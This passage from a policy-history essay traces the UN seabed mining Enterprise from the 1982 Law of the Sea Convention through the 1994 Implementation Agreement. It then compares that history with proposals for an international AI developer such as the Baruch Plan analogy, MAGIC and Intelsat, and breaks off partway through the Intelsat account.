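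The resolution allowed these "pioneer investors" to register their sites with the Preparatory Commission. To qualify, an investor generally had to have spent at least $30 million before 1983 on preparing to mine, though developing states had two more years. The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union as possible pioneers and provided for four multinational consortia, most of them with American members. The state backing an application had to have signed the Convention, which gave governments a practical reason to sign.

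Registration gave a pioneer the exclusive right to explore an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, half of which it had to give up in stages, but it could not yet mine commercially. Once the Convention was in force, the Authority had to approve the pioneer's plan of work if the pioneer had met the conditions. The pioneer would also have priority for production authorizations over everyone except the Enterprise.

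Pioneers also took on duties to the Enterprise. They had to offer two sites of equal value, so that the Preparatory Commission could reserve one. They also had to train staff for the Enterprise and, if the Commission asked, explore the reserved site in return for their costs plus interest. The Commission could therefore start collecting surveyed sites for the Enterprise years before it had a Board.

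## The industrialized states' case against it

In August 1980 Elliot Richardson, President Carter's ambassador to the conference, announced that the treaty text was "in very close to final form" and predicted that the talks would end in 1981. Ronald Reagan then won the presidency on a platform that, as Molitor records, criticized the conference for paying too much attention to countries unable to mine the seabed. In March 1981 his administration told the other delegations that it would not negotiate further until it had reviewed the whole draft. It also dismissed the leading American negotiators. The conference's two sessions that year made little progress because the United States refused to discuss anything of substance.

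The mining companies disagreed about the draft, as Van Dyke and Yuen (1982) show in *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"*, a law article that defends the common heritage principle. A director of Kennecott Copper had written that there would be no American ocean mining industry if an earlier version became law in anything like that form. An executive of Royal Dutch/Shell, which belonged to a different mining group, thought the text was probably the best anyone could get. *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1981), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, described the review as partly a response to complaints that the treaty failed to defend American mining interests and sensitive technology.

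Reagan announced the result on 29 January 1982, in a statement that the Reagan Library (1982) has published. He found most of the treaty acceptable, but not the mining rules. He promised to support ratification if the conference changed them to meet six objectives:

- The treaty would not deter seabed mining.
- Qualified miners, present and future, would have assured access to the minerals, and the Enterprise would not monopolize them.
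- Each state's say in decisions would reflect its interests and its financial contribution.
- No amendment would take effect without the approval of the participating states, which in the American case meant the Senate.
- The treaty would set no other undesirable precedents for international organizations.
- The Senate would be likely to approve it. To that end, it should not force companies to transfer technology or let national liberation movements take part and receive money.

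The two sides debated these points at a symposium in Berkeley on 20 February, and Buderi and Caron (1985) published the proceedings as *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea*. James Malone, Reagan's chief negotiator, presented the objections, and Leigh Ratiner, an adviser to the delegation, defended them. Engo, the chairman of the seabed committee, replied in detail, and Alvaro de Soto of Peru spoke for the Group of 77.

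### The vote of 30 April 1982

The conference made some concessions at its final session. *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?*, a compilation in law professor Jon Van Dyke's archive, lists a virtually guaranteed American seat on the Council and the resolution protecting pioneer investors. These concessions did not satisfy the administration, which insisted on a vote. The conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it. The Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reported that the delegates had hoped for consensus and that the American position had disturbed some mining companies.

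Reagan announced on 9 July that he would not sign the convention, and pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982). This figure exaggerates the support for his position, since it includes the Soviet bloc, most of which abstained because it thought the conference had already given the United States too much.

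The other large industrialized states were divided, although they had voted together three years earlier. In 1979 a UN trade and development board adopted a resolution declaring that national mining of the seabed before a treaty would be invalid under international law. Only nine states voted against it, including all five in the table. The table draws on records in Van Dyke and Yuen, Molitor, and the Van Dyke archive.

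| State | 1979 resolution against national mining | 1982 vote on the Convention | Signed by September 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | No |
| United Kingdom | Against | Abstained | No |
| West Germany | Against | Abstained | No |
| France | Against | For | Yes |
| Japan | Against | For | Yes |

All five also passed their own seabed mining laws between 1980 and 1982, so France and Japan had hardly adopted the Group of 77's view. But they had a practical reason to sign, because signing allowed them to back pioneer investors.

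It is unclear from the votes which objections each government shared. Engo said a number of Western states shared the United States' worry about amendments. He also claimed that most developed countries' delegations did not consider it discriminatory to help the Enterprise start at the same time as its competitors. He had an interest in making the Americans look isolated, though the French and Japanese votes fit his account. Ratiner predicted that the Western allies would not join a treaty without the United States. If he meant they would not sign, he was wrong, but signing did not make a state a party, and most industrialized states stayed out until 1994.

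### Paying for a competitor

The Americans' main complaint about the Enterprise was that Western taxpayers and companies would have to fund and equip a business that competed with them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), which made the free-market case after the vote, put the cost of the first mine at $1.2 billion in 1979 dollars. The United States would cover a quarter of that, with $150 million in interest-free loans and $150 million in guarantees. A private miner would pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year for exploration rights. The foundation cited estimates that each 25-year contract would bring the Authority between $400 million and $800 million. The Enterprise would be exempt from such payments in its early years.

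Malone thought sensible companies would give up mining independently and form joint ventures with the Enterprise or with developing countries. He said the Enterprise could end up with a monopoly in some scenarios. Engo replied that the two sides would have equal numbers of sites, and that states and companies would do most of the mining because they had more money and experience. The industrialized states would also be members of the Enterprise, so he saw no reason to treat it as an enemy. He too expected joint ventures, but welcomed them because partners would bring their own technology and nobody would have to force a transfer. His forecast was similar to Malone's, but they disagreed about whether private firms should be able to succeed alone.

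The duty to sell technology caused even more resentment. Malone called it a "forced sale" of one of America's greatest assets. The Heritage Foundation said the Authority might pass equipment such as undersea robots and low-light cameras to the Soviet bloc, despite American export controls. It also reported that at least four major suppliers had told an industry association in writing that they would not sell to the mining consortia because the treaty did not protect their technology well enough.

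Engo stressed the limits on this duty and said that the text did not require companies to hand over proprietary data. That reassurance was weak, because the treaty's definition of technology included designs and know-how. He argued more convincingly that developers would want to sell their equipment anyway, to recover some of their spending on it.

But this argument weakened both sides' positions, as Engo recognized. If technology would be easy to buy, he asked, why did developing countries need a compulsory transfer, and why did industrialized countries oppose a rule that nobody would use? The Group of 77 wanted the rule as insurance against companies agreeing among themselves not to sell. But even an unlikely claim on a company's most valuable secrets was a risk to that company, and the suppliers' letters suggest that the rule was doing harm before it came into force.

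### Protection for mines on land

Malone described the production ceiling as protectionist. It benefited countries that sold these metals, whereas the United States consumed them and wanted more at lower prices. Ratiner said that after about 1990 or 2000, most of the world's manganese ore would be in South Africa and the Soviet Union. Manganese was essential to steelmaking, and Americans remembered how the oil cartel had hurt their economy in the 1970s.

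De Soto answered that he had spent several years trying to set up a copper cartel and had found that "it just can't be done". Developed countries, he argued, produced too much of these metals themselves, and the world did not need them as widely as it needed oil. His experience is good evidence about copper, but it is less reassuring about manganese if Ratiner was right that two countries would soon hold most of the ore.

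Engo defended the ceiling by citing the 1970 Declaration of Principles, which the United States had voted for and which included language on minimizing harm from fluctuating raw material prices. Ratiner objected that this language appeared only in the preamble and that his government had never accepted it as a guide to the treaty. De Soto thought a preamble mattered more in a declaration of principles than in an ordinary legal text. The Declaration's text could not settle the dispute, because delegates had agreed to it partly by leaving such questions open.

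Molitor replies, more practically, that the ceiling was too high to matter. He cites a study by the analysts Antrim and Sebenius, who expected that the treaty's terms would not significantly deter mining for decades, and says that State Department projections agreed about the ceiling. But these forecasts depended on the nickel market, because slow growth in nickel consumption would leave companies little room under the ceiling. Few companies would want to open a mine in such a market, but they had to plan long before they knew what the market would be. Conrad Welling of Ocean Minerals Company, one of the consortia, said that starting the industry would take ten years and $1.5 billion. He thought no company could begin until it was sure of both its site and its production quota.

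### Money without matching votes

The United States expected to be the largest contributor to the Authority and the Enterprise, and perhaps the largest investor and consumer. Yet the draft that Malone criticized in February 1982 gave it no guaranteed seat on the Council. Ratiner pointed out that the socialist states of Eastern Europe had three guaranteed seats, whether or not they mined or consumed the minerals. He denied that the Americans wanted a veto like the one five powers hold in the UN Security Council.

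The aims Malone described to a House of Representatives committee on 23 February were still very ambitious. He said a nation with a vital stake should have "affirmative influence" on the issues that mattered most to it and be able to prevent decisions that harmed it. Malone had asked for much the same at Berkeley three days earlier, and de Soto took it to mean that the United States wanted to impose any rule it liked and block any it disliked. Malone also wanted companies to be free to mine minerals other than nodules until the Authority had adopted rules for those minerals. De Soto reasoned that if the United States could block those rules, the Authority would never control anything but nodules.

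Engo gave several reasons for refusing special votes to the largest funders. States would contribute only until the Authority could support itself, so he thought a temporary payment could not justify a permanent privilege. The most sensitive decisions already required consensus. At his request, the Western states had also drafted the Council's categories for consumers and investors themselves. He answered the fear of an overbearing majority by contrasting its "unproven tyranny" with the proven tyranny of a minority that used vetoes at the United Nations.

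The argument about temporary payments was less convincing for the Enterprise than for the Authority's office costs. Lenders to a mine remain at risk until it repays them, and the states would be repaid last. The conference eventually reserved a Council seat for the largest consumer, in practice the United States. This addressed the complaint about membership but did little to address the one about influence, since one vote out of 36 could not stop a directive to the Enterprise.

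### Amendments without consent

Ratiner said the Review Conference provision would by itself prevent ratification. The draft allowed two-thirds of the member states to make changes to the mining system that would bind the rest. The American constitution requires the Senate's consent to a treaty, and Malone argued that other countries should not be able to amend a treaty without that consent. A dissenting state could withdraw, but he thought withdrawal would not help a country whose companies had already invested heavily under the treaty.

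Engo denied that the constitutional problem was real, because amendments would go to every state for ratification and take effect only after a delay. This did not answer the objection, since a state that used the delay to reject an amendment would still be bound by it. He had a better political argument, which was that if every change needed consensus, states that liked the parallel system could keep it forever by refusing to agree, even if the review found that it had failed. The Group of 77 had accepted the system in 1976 partly because Kissinger promised that states could reconsider it.

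He also doubted that the dispute would matter, because alliances and technology would have changed in twenty years, but he admitted that he had nothing helpful to offer on the subject. Of all the American objections, this one received the least satisfactory answer. The final text raised the required majority to three-quarters but still let the majority bind everyone. The Heritage Foundation warned that a future majority might deny American miners a full return on their investment or exclude them altogether. The protection for existing contracts made a reduced return less likely than the foundation implied, but exclusion was a real possibility for companies that had not yet signed a contract.

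### No certainty of a site

Malone said the draft gave no assurance that a qualified American company would receive a contract. He proposed that the Authority accept the sponsoring state's word that an applicant was qualified, unless technical experts unanimously found it false or improper. The Heritage Foundation went further, claiming that nothing in the treaty obliged the Authority ever to grant a licence.

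That claim was wrong, and Engo pointed to the rules that made it very hard for the Council to reject a plan. Molitor quotes Richardson's description of approval as "well-nigh automatic". To frustrate the system, three-quarters of the Council would have to deliberately elect unsuitable people to the Legal and Technical Commission. The objectors had a stronger case about the next stage, since a company with a contract still needed a production authorization and might not get one.

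The concession to pioneer investors dealt with much of the immediate problem. In January Reagan had asked for assured access for current and future miners, but in July he complained only about access for future ones. A White House paper in the Reagan Library nevertheless concluded that the final text met none of his objectives on seabed mining.

Each side also claimed that banks would refuse to finance mining on the other's terms. The Heritage Foundation cited a mining banker who thought the treaty's restrictions would deter lenders. De Soto doubted that any bank "in its right mind" would invest outside the treaty once the conference had adopted it. Both could have been right, especially since Reagan acknowledged in July that markets did not yet justify commercial mining.

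### Principle or terms

A state might raise these objections because it opposes any international body that mines, however fair its rules. Another might accept an international operator but object to the terms of this one, which had privileges its competitors lacked and money its funders could not control. The difference matters for any later proposal because renegotiating the terms could satisfy only the second state.

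Parts of the American case were clearly matters of principle. The Heritage Foundation held that a natural resource belongs to those who take the risk of finding it and work to extract it, a view incompatible with the idea of a common heritage. It also feared that the treaty would legitimize the New International Economic Order and spread its methods to other organizations. It preferred an agreement among mining states with neither an Authority nor an Enterprise. But its objections to the Enterprise itself were to the guaranteed funding and the technology transfer, which were terms of the arrangement rather than matters of principle.

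The government's formal demands were also about terms. Neither the six objectives nor the five problems that Reagan listed in July included a demand to abolish the Enterprise. Malone wanted to redesign the parallel system so that private companies could operate independently, which would have left the Enterprise in place. In 1976, a Republican administration had offered to help finance an international operator. Supporters of the treaty still rely on this record. For example, UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* maintains that Reagan objected only to certain mining provisions.

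The best evidence against that reading is Reagan's diary entry for 29 June 1982, which records a decision not to sign the treaty "even without seabed mining provisions" (quoted in Groves 2007, *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*). This suggests that his opposition went beyond the published list. It does not show that he objected to an international operator as such, because a treaty without the mining provisions would have had no Enterprise. He also wrote the entry two months after the negotiations had failed, so it is uncertain evidence of what he would have accepted in January.

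People close to the talks saw other motives. Ratiner later wrote, in a passage Molitor quotes, that the treaty was incompatible with Reagan's apparent desire for a world in which the United States simply announced its policies. In the introduction to the Berkeley papers, Buderi argues that the administration disliked sharing authority over the seabed and was less willing to compromise because it believed it could get the treaty's benefits without signing. A government confident of its rights to navigate and mine outside the treaty had less need to give up any of its six objectives.

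The industrialized states as a group seem to have been swayed more by the Enterprise's terms than by the principle of an international operator. France and Japan signed a treaty that contained the Enterprise with all its privileges, so the states able to mine were not united in opposing such an operator. Objections to either the terms or the principle could explain the abstentions by Britain and West Germany. The conclusion is less certain for the United States, because principle probably affected how much it asked for and how little it would concede.

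The distinction also had limits in practice, because the disputed terms were meant to make the Enterprise viable. De Soto complained that Malone had questioned every part of the bargain that followed Kissinger's offer, including the financing and the technology. Engo insisted that the Enterprise "must not be stillborn". To satisfy the Americans fully, the Enterprise would have had to compete without forced technology transfers or special advantages, and Peru's delegate had thought in 1974 that it could not.

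## How the 1994 Agreement shelved the Enterprise

By 1990 the Convention was close to entering into force without the states whose money the Enterprise needed. Sixty states had to join before it took effect, and nearly all of those that had joined were developing countries. In *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, Anderson (1995), a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, counts Iceland as the only developed state among the first fifty parties and adds that the first sixty paid only a small part of the UN's budget. Members were to fund the Enterprise's first mine in proportion to their UN contributions, so most of the money would have been missing.

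The states that had fought for the Enterprise also expected less from it by then. The International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), a collection of papers from the talks that changed the treaty, says the Group of 77 increasingly accepted that seabed mining was much less promising than it had seemed in the 1970s. Private investment had virtually stopped, and state research programmes had shrunk. The nickel market had weakened too. Consumption was growing by about 4 per cent a year in the late 1970s, and at that rate the production ceiling would have allowed eight to ten mines by 2000. Growth averaged only 1.6 per cent between 1972 and 1986, which left room for about two.

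The Cold War was also ending, and many governments were selling state companies and relying more on markets. In August 1989 the Group of 77 offered to discuss the Convention without preconditions. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, invited about thirty governments to informal talks in July 1990 and told them that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century. The United States was sceptical at first but took part.

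### Four years of informal talks

The talks ran to fifteen rounds and ended in June 1994. Pérez de Cuéllar's successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, opened them to all states in 1992, and 100 states registered for the November 1993 round. Nobody kept official records, so delegates could try out solutions without committing their governments. Britain began with a list of seven difficulties, which soon grew to nine. The Reagan administration had already raised many of them, though one of the additions, protection of the marine environment, proved uncontroversial.

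Delegates agreed early on the main change to the Enterprise. By July 1991 they had accepted that it might begin with joint ventures, which would spare governments the cost of its first mine, but said this should not limit its later options or its autonomy. Joint ventures also weakened the case for forcing companies to sell their technology, as Engo had argued in 1982.

Developing countries that had already ratified the Convention opposed renegotiating it, which made it hard to find a legal form for the changes. In April 1993 a UN note listed four options. One was to set up an initial Authority and Enterprise, and hold a conference on the permanent rules once mining became feasible. Governments would then have had to reopen the dispute just as mining was about to become profitable. Delegates chose instead to settle the substance immediately in an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI.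 According to Anderson, the word avoided any suggestion of renegotiation but was broad enough to allow substantive changes. The Agreement left the wording of Part XI unchanged but provided that its own rules would prevail wherever the two conflicted.

### The Dutch proposal to abolish the Enterprise

The Netherlands thought that joint ventures did not go far enough and wanted to delete the Enterprise altogether. In a paper of 7 August 1992, which the International Seabed Authority reprints, the Dutch delegation argued mainly that the Enterprise would have only one business. A mining group could stop collecting nodules when metal prices fell and cover its losses from other activities. The Enterprise would have no other activities to cover its losses, and its equipment might be out of date by the time mining resumed, so the delegation argued that the common heritage would become a "common burden".

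The Dutch also expected enormous overheads, since a complete metals business needs ships, processing plants, storage and a sales organization. They considered the interest-free loans and the exemption from payments unfair competition. They also pointed out that the Assembly and the Council, both political bodies, would direct an organization that delegates had just agreed should be free from political domination.

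In their alternative, private consortia would do the mining. The Authority would register sites, collect royalties or taxes, cover its own costs, and pass the rest on to developing countries. Contracts could also give developing countries a part in the work. The Dutch doubted that many of these countries would benefit from taking part, because the technology was of little use for other kinds of mining.

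The Dutch plan was close to the licensing system that the Group of 77 had rejected in the 1970s. The objection that the Enterprise would depend on a single business was strong. Joint ventures only partly answer it, because a partner can share a loss but the Enterprise still has no other income to cover its own share. But the Dutch plan mainly addressed how profits would be distributed, and the Group of 77 still wanted direct involvement in the industry. Delegates therefore kept the Enterprise and changed its terms.

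### The Boat Paper

In August 1993 an anonymous draft agreement circulated among the delegates, and it became known as the "Boat Paper" for the picture of a boat on its cover. It was the work of a group from eleven developed and developing countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, Jamaica, Germany, Britain and the United States. Anderson calls it a decisive turning point, and the other delegates were soon working from its text.

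Under the draft, the Enterprise's first operation would be a joint venture, states would owe no money, the Secretariat would do the preparatory work, and the Council would decide when the Enterprise should start. The Council had no deadline for considering the question. A revised version in November gave a contractor priority as the Enterprise's partner in the area it had given up, and allowed the contractor to apply for that area if the Enterprise had not begun work there within ten years.

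The final text was somewhat more favorable to the Enterprise. It extended the ten-year period to fifteen years and named events that would require the Council to consider the Enterprise's independence. The UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

### The new terms for the Enterprise

The rules on the Enterprise are in the six paragraphs of section 2 of the Agreement's annex (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994).

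Paragraph 1 leaves the Enterprise without an organization of its own. The Authority's Secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions, and the Secretary-General appoints a staff member as interim Director-General to oversee them. The eight functions are limited to gathering or assessing information on metal markets, environmental research, prospecting data, technology, the reserved areas, joint ventures, trained staff and ways of managing the Enterprise later.

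Paragraph 2 sets out how the Enterprise can become independent. The Council must take up the question if either of two things happens:

- The Council approves another operator's plan for commercial mining.
- The Council receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise.

If joint ventures with the Enterprise accord with "sound commercial principles", the Council must issue a directive making the Enterprise independent of the Secretariat. The annex does not define the phrase. The 1982 statute used the same words to describe how the Enterprise should run its business, but the 1994 Agreement made them a condition for operating independently. A minority on the Council could probably block the directive by disputing whether the condition was met. The Authority has not approved any commercial mining, and none of the joint ventures that companies and states have proposed had produced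 a mine by 2026.

Another part of the annex makes it harder for the Council to delay the first event indefinitely. A state whose company intends to apply for a commercial mining contract can ask the Council to adopt the necessary rules, which the Council must then do within two years. If it misses the deadline, it must still deal with any pending application under the existing principles. Approving one would presumably require the Council to consider the Enterprise's independence.

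The Enterprise must use joint ventures only for its "initial" operations, so it could later mine alone. But paragraph 3 frees the member states from any duty to finance its mines, including those it runs with a partner. The United States, which had expected to be the largest contributor, would now owe nothing for the first mine. A government that wanted to give the Enterprise an interest-free loan might not be allowed to, because the annex prohibits subsidies for seabed mining beyond those that world trade rules permit. The Enterprise's main asset in a joint venture would therefore be the reserved areas, as a UN note had suggested in 1991.

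Under paragraph 4, the Enterprise has the same obligations as contractors and needs a contract with the Authority. This appears to end its exemption from payments, and the annex elsewhere refers to payments from "contractors, including the Enterprise".

Under paragraph 5, the contractor that gave up a reserved area has the right of first refusal to become the Enterprise's partner there. This weakens the Enterprise's bargaining position, because other companies may not prepare an offer that the contractor can match. If the Enterprise does not apply for the area within fifteen years, the contractor may apply for it, provided it offers in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner.

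The fifteen years start when the contractor gives up the area or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later. If a contractor gave up an area in 2000 and the Enterprise became independent in 2030, the contractor could not apply until 2045. An Enterprise that is still part of the Secretariat therefore cannot lose an area to the original contractor under this rule.

Under the last paragraph, the 1982 statute and the Convention's other rules on the Enterprise must be read in line with these changes. Read that way, the statute remains in force, including its provisions for a Governing Board and an elected Director-General. Governments could still set up the Enterprise without a new treaty, but they would have to find the money.

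### The other mining rules

The Agreement also cancelled contractors' duty to sell technology to the Enterprise. The Enterprise must now seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If it fails, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help it buy the technology on fair commercial terms that protect intellectual property. States promise to cooperate, but the Authority can no longer use the old penalties against a contractor that refuses to sell.

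The Agreement also removed the production ceiling and the tonnage reserved for the Enterprise. In place of the ceiling, its annex applies the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main treaty on world trade, which limits subsidies, and forbids states to favour seabed metals over those from land. Developing countries whose mines suffer from seabed competition can receive assistance, but only from the Authority's surplus income and voluntary contributions. During the talks, at least one delegation doubted that these trade principles could adequately replace the ceiling.

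The new voting rules changed the balance of power most, because they created chambers within the Council and let a majority of any one chamber block a decision. The major consumers, the largest investors and the major exporters each have a chamber of four, so three members of any of these chambers can block a decision. Under the 1982 rules, blocking a directive to the Enterprise took thirteen votes. The developing states elected for special interests or geographical balance form a single chamber. Their veto was a late addition, since the November 1993 draft created chambers only for the other three groups.

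The United States would gain further safeguards if it joined. One of the consumers' seats belongs to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force, so the United States would keep it even if another economy became larger. A new Finance Committee of fifteen members must include the five largest contributors until the Authority can pay its own administrative costs. The Council and Assembly must base their financial decisions on the committee's recommendations, and the committee decides matters of substance by consensus, so a single large contributor can hold up a budget.

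The 1994 Agreement abolished the Review Conference. The Assembly may review the system at any time if the Council recommends it, but amendments must follow the Convention's ordinary procedure, which requires consensus in the Council. Any Council member can therefore block an amendment by formally objecting. An adopted amendment still binds every member once three-quarters have ratified it. The Agreement thus addressed the American objection to amendments without the Senate's consent by giving the United States a Council seat from which it could block them, rather than by exempting it from those adopted.

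The following table compares the main terms.

| Subject | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the Enterprise | Its own Board, Director-General and staff | The Secretariat, until the Council makes the Enterprise independent |
| First mine | Alone or with partners | Only through a joint venture |
| Funding | Members lend half without interest and guarantee the other half | Members have no duty to pay |
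| Enterprise's payments to the Authority | Exempt for up to ten years after production begins | Same obligations as contractors |
| Reserved areas | The Enterprise has first refusal and can choose its partners | The original contractor has first refusal of a joint venture and may apply after fifteen years |
| Technology | Contractors must sell or license it on commercial terms | Open market or joint ventures, with requests for help if these fail |
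| Production | Ceiling based on nickel, with 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise | No ceiling; trade rules apply |
| Developing exporters | Compensation or other assistance, with no specified source of money | Assistance from the Authority's surplus and voluntary contributions |
| Voting in the Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Usually two-thirds, with a veto for each chamber; consensus for some subjects |
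| Rejecting a plan that the Legal and Technical Commission recommends | Every member except the sponsor must agree | Two-thirds, including a majority in every chamber |
| Contractors' fixed fees | $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from approval | $250,000 to apply for one phase; annual fee only from commercial production |
| Review | Conference fifteen years after mining begins; three-quarters can change the system | No conference; amendments need consensus in the Council |

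The new rules make a recommended plan slightly easier to reject. Under the 1982 rules, one friendly government could save it, whereas it now takes at least two members of a small chamber. But a company with an approved plan for commercial mining no longer has to compete for a production authorization.

### Bringing in the industrialized states

The Agreement had to take effect quickly, because the Convention was due to enter into force on 16 November 1994. Governments did not want some states to follow the old mining rules while others followed the new ones. Any state that joined the Convention after July 1994 therefore accepted the Agreement automatically, and no state could accept the Agreement without also joining the Convention.

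States that had already ratified the Convention could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure, which bound them after twelve months unless they objected. Their governments therefore did not need a second ratification in parliament. Other states could apply the Agreement provisionally and take part in the Authority while they completed their own procedures. The Agreement needed forty parties to enter into force, including seven states that had invested in seabed mining, at least five of them developed countries, so developing countries could not bring it into force by themselves.

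The Agreement quickly gained support, with more than forty states signing on 29 July 1994, the day after the vote. By 23 January 1995, Anderson reports, 71 states and the European Community had signed, and twelve states, including Germany and Italy, had accepted the Agreement as binding. Russia had abstained in July but by then was applying the Agreement provisionally, so all thirteen of the investor states he lists were taking part in some form.

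The Convention had sixty parties in November 1993, compared with 171 states and the European Union today. Some of the later parties would have joined anyway, since developing countries were ratifying before the talks ended. The Agreement's more distinctive achievement was to bring in states such as Germany and Britain, which had refused to sign the Convention in 1982. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994 but has ratified neither treaty. It was a provisional member of the Authority until 16 November 1998, the latest date allowed, and has been outside the Authority since.

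### A rescue or a surrender

Anderson judges that the Agreement rescued the Convention from an uncertain fate and struck a fair balance between the common heritage principle and the industrialized states' position. He worked for one of the governments behind the Boat Paper, so he was hardly neutral, but his claim about participation has proved largely correct. Without the Agreement, the Authority would probably have begun as an organization of developing countries supervising an industry that other countries controlled.

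The opposing view is that the Agreement's annex removed the substance of the common heritage principle, which its preamble had reaffirmed. The best argument for this view rests on the bargain that followed Kissinger's offer, which gave companies permanent access and promised the Enterprise money and technology. The 1994 Agreement kept the companies' access, on easier terms, but removed the Enterprise's guarantees of money and technology. It also removed the production ceiling that protected the mines of developing exporters. A developing country that had accepted private companies only because the Enterprise would be able to compete with them could reasonably feel cheated.

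How much of the principle the Agreement preserved depends on what the principle required. Neither Pardo's plan nor the 1970 Declaration had required an international operator, and the Agreement kept the ban on national claims, the aim of sharing the benefits, and the Authority's exclusive control of the Area. But it removed most of the Group of 77's version of the principle, in which developing countries would help run the industry as well as receive a share of the income. For a state that held that view, the new system was uncomfortably close to licensing.

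The guarantees that developing states gave up were also worth less than they appeared, because most of the countries that would have owed large sums were outside the Convention. Even full funding would have paid for a mine that few people in 1994 expected to become profitable for many years. The loss would become more serious if nodule mining ever became profitable, because private contractors could then raise money for their mines, while the Enterprise would have to find a partner and persuade the Council to let it operate.

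## Proposals for an exclusive international AI developer, compared with the Enterprise

An exclusive international AI developer would have the kind of monopoly that the Group of 77 sought in 1974 and never obtained. Its proponents took the idea from elsewhere. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies, and its examples of an international monopoly are two related American plans for atomic energy. It mentions one author, Paul Nemitz, who uses the Law of the Sea Convention as a model, but he was interested in the convention's institutions for enforcing a treaty, including an international court. No author appears to have used the Enterprise as a precedent for AI, so the comparison below is original.

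### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, while countries kept the safer work, such as medical research. The group did not trust inspection alone. If countries could legally run dangerous plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for, and a government could later switch it to weapons. Under the proposal, only the Authority could run such plants, so finding one run by anyone else would be enough to show a violation.

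Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties that no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and refused to give up its veto, and governments never adopted the plan.

The Group of 77 wanted an international operator mainly for income and control, whereas Acheson and Lilienthal wanted one because they thought nobody could police the alternative. A licensing body that collects royalties might satisfy much of the Group of 77's demand, but it would not address Acheson and Lilienthal's concern if inspection really is inadequate. Most of the case for an exclusive AI developer rests on a similar concern about policing.

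According to Maas and Villalobos, Daniel Dewey applied the idea to AI by suggesting a joint international project with a monopoly over hazardous development. He admitted it might be politically intractable. Other authors have proposed international developers without a monopoly, which would work alongside private companies as the Enterprise was meant to. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite the atomic body as one precedent for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would help poorer societies use advanced systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for Frontier AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would train models jointly and might license organizations in each country to offer access to them.

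### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a short paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), is the best-known proposal for a monopoly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that can match or outperform people at most valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. Signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs and would check that other signatories did the same. Specialized systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue.

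Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, so testing the finished product could come too late. Somebody therefore has to supervise training and be able to stop it, and they conclude that this requires a single facility and a ban everywhere else. That does not quite follow, because inspectors could also supervise training at several licensed laboratories. The paper suggests something similar for the larger models below the banned size, which national regulators would monitor and audit.

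Their better argument for a monopoly is that competition can discourage safer designs. These may be slower to develop and less capable, so a company that adopts them could lose customers to a less careful rival. A developer without rivals could wait without that risk. The consortium would begin with models as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and expand their abilities only if it succeeded. Otherwise, it would stop building until researchers found a better method.

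It would also be one of the most secure places on Earth. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and staff would undergo background checks and could not do similar work after leaving. The paper suggests a neutral location such as Singapore. It acknowledges that centralizing research could slow progress on safety, and proposes a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

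Member countries would share the benefits equitably. The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on to another country. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, so the shared benefits would be partly a reward for joining.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether their proposal is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then build a treaty on those bans. They do not say how members would vote, how much each would pay, what existing companies would receive for giving up their most advanced work, or when governments would review the arrangement. The seabed negotiators spent much of the 1970s arguing about these same subjects.

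### Intelsat

A later group of proposals deals with those subjects by copying Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global communications satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts Intelsat's history. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI.

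The United States wanted an international satellite system in the early 1960s even though it could have built one alone. It was losing the space race and hoped to win influence in developing countries by connecting them. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but American officials expected that system to serve mainly rich countries, where most of the calls were. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global network with other nations.

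The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. It dealt instead with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. They signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. Other countries could join later.

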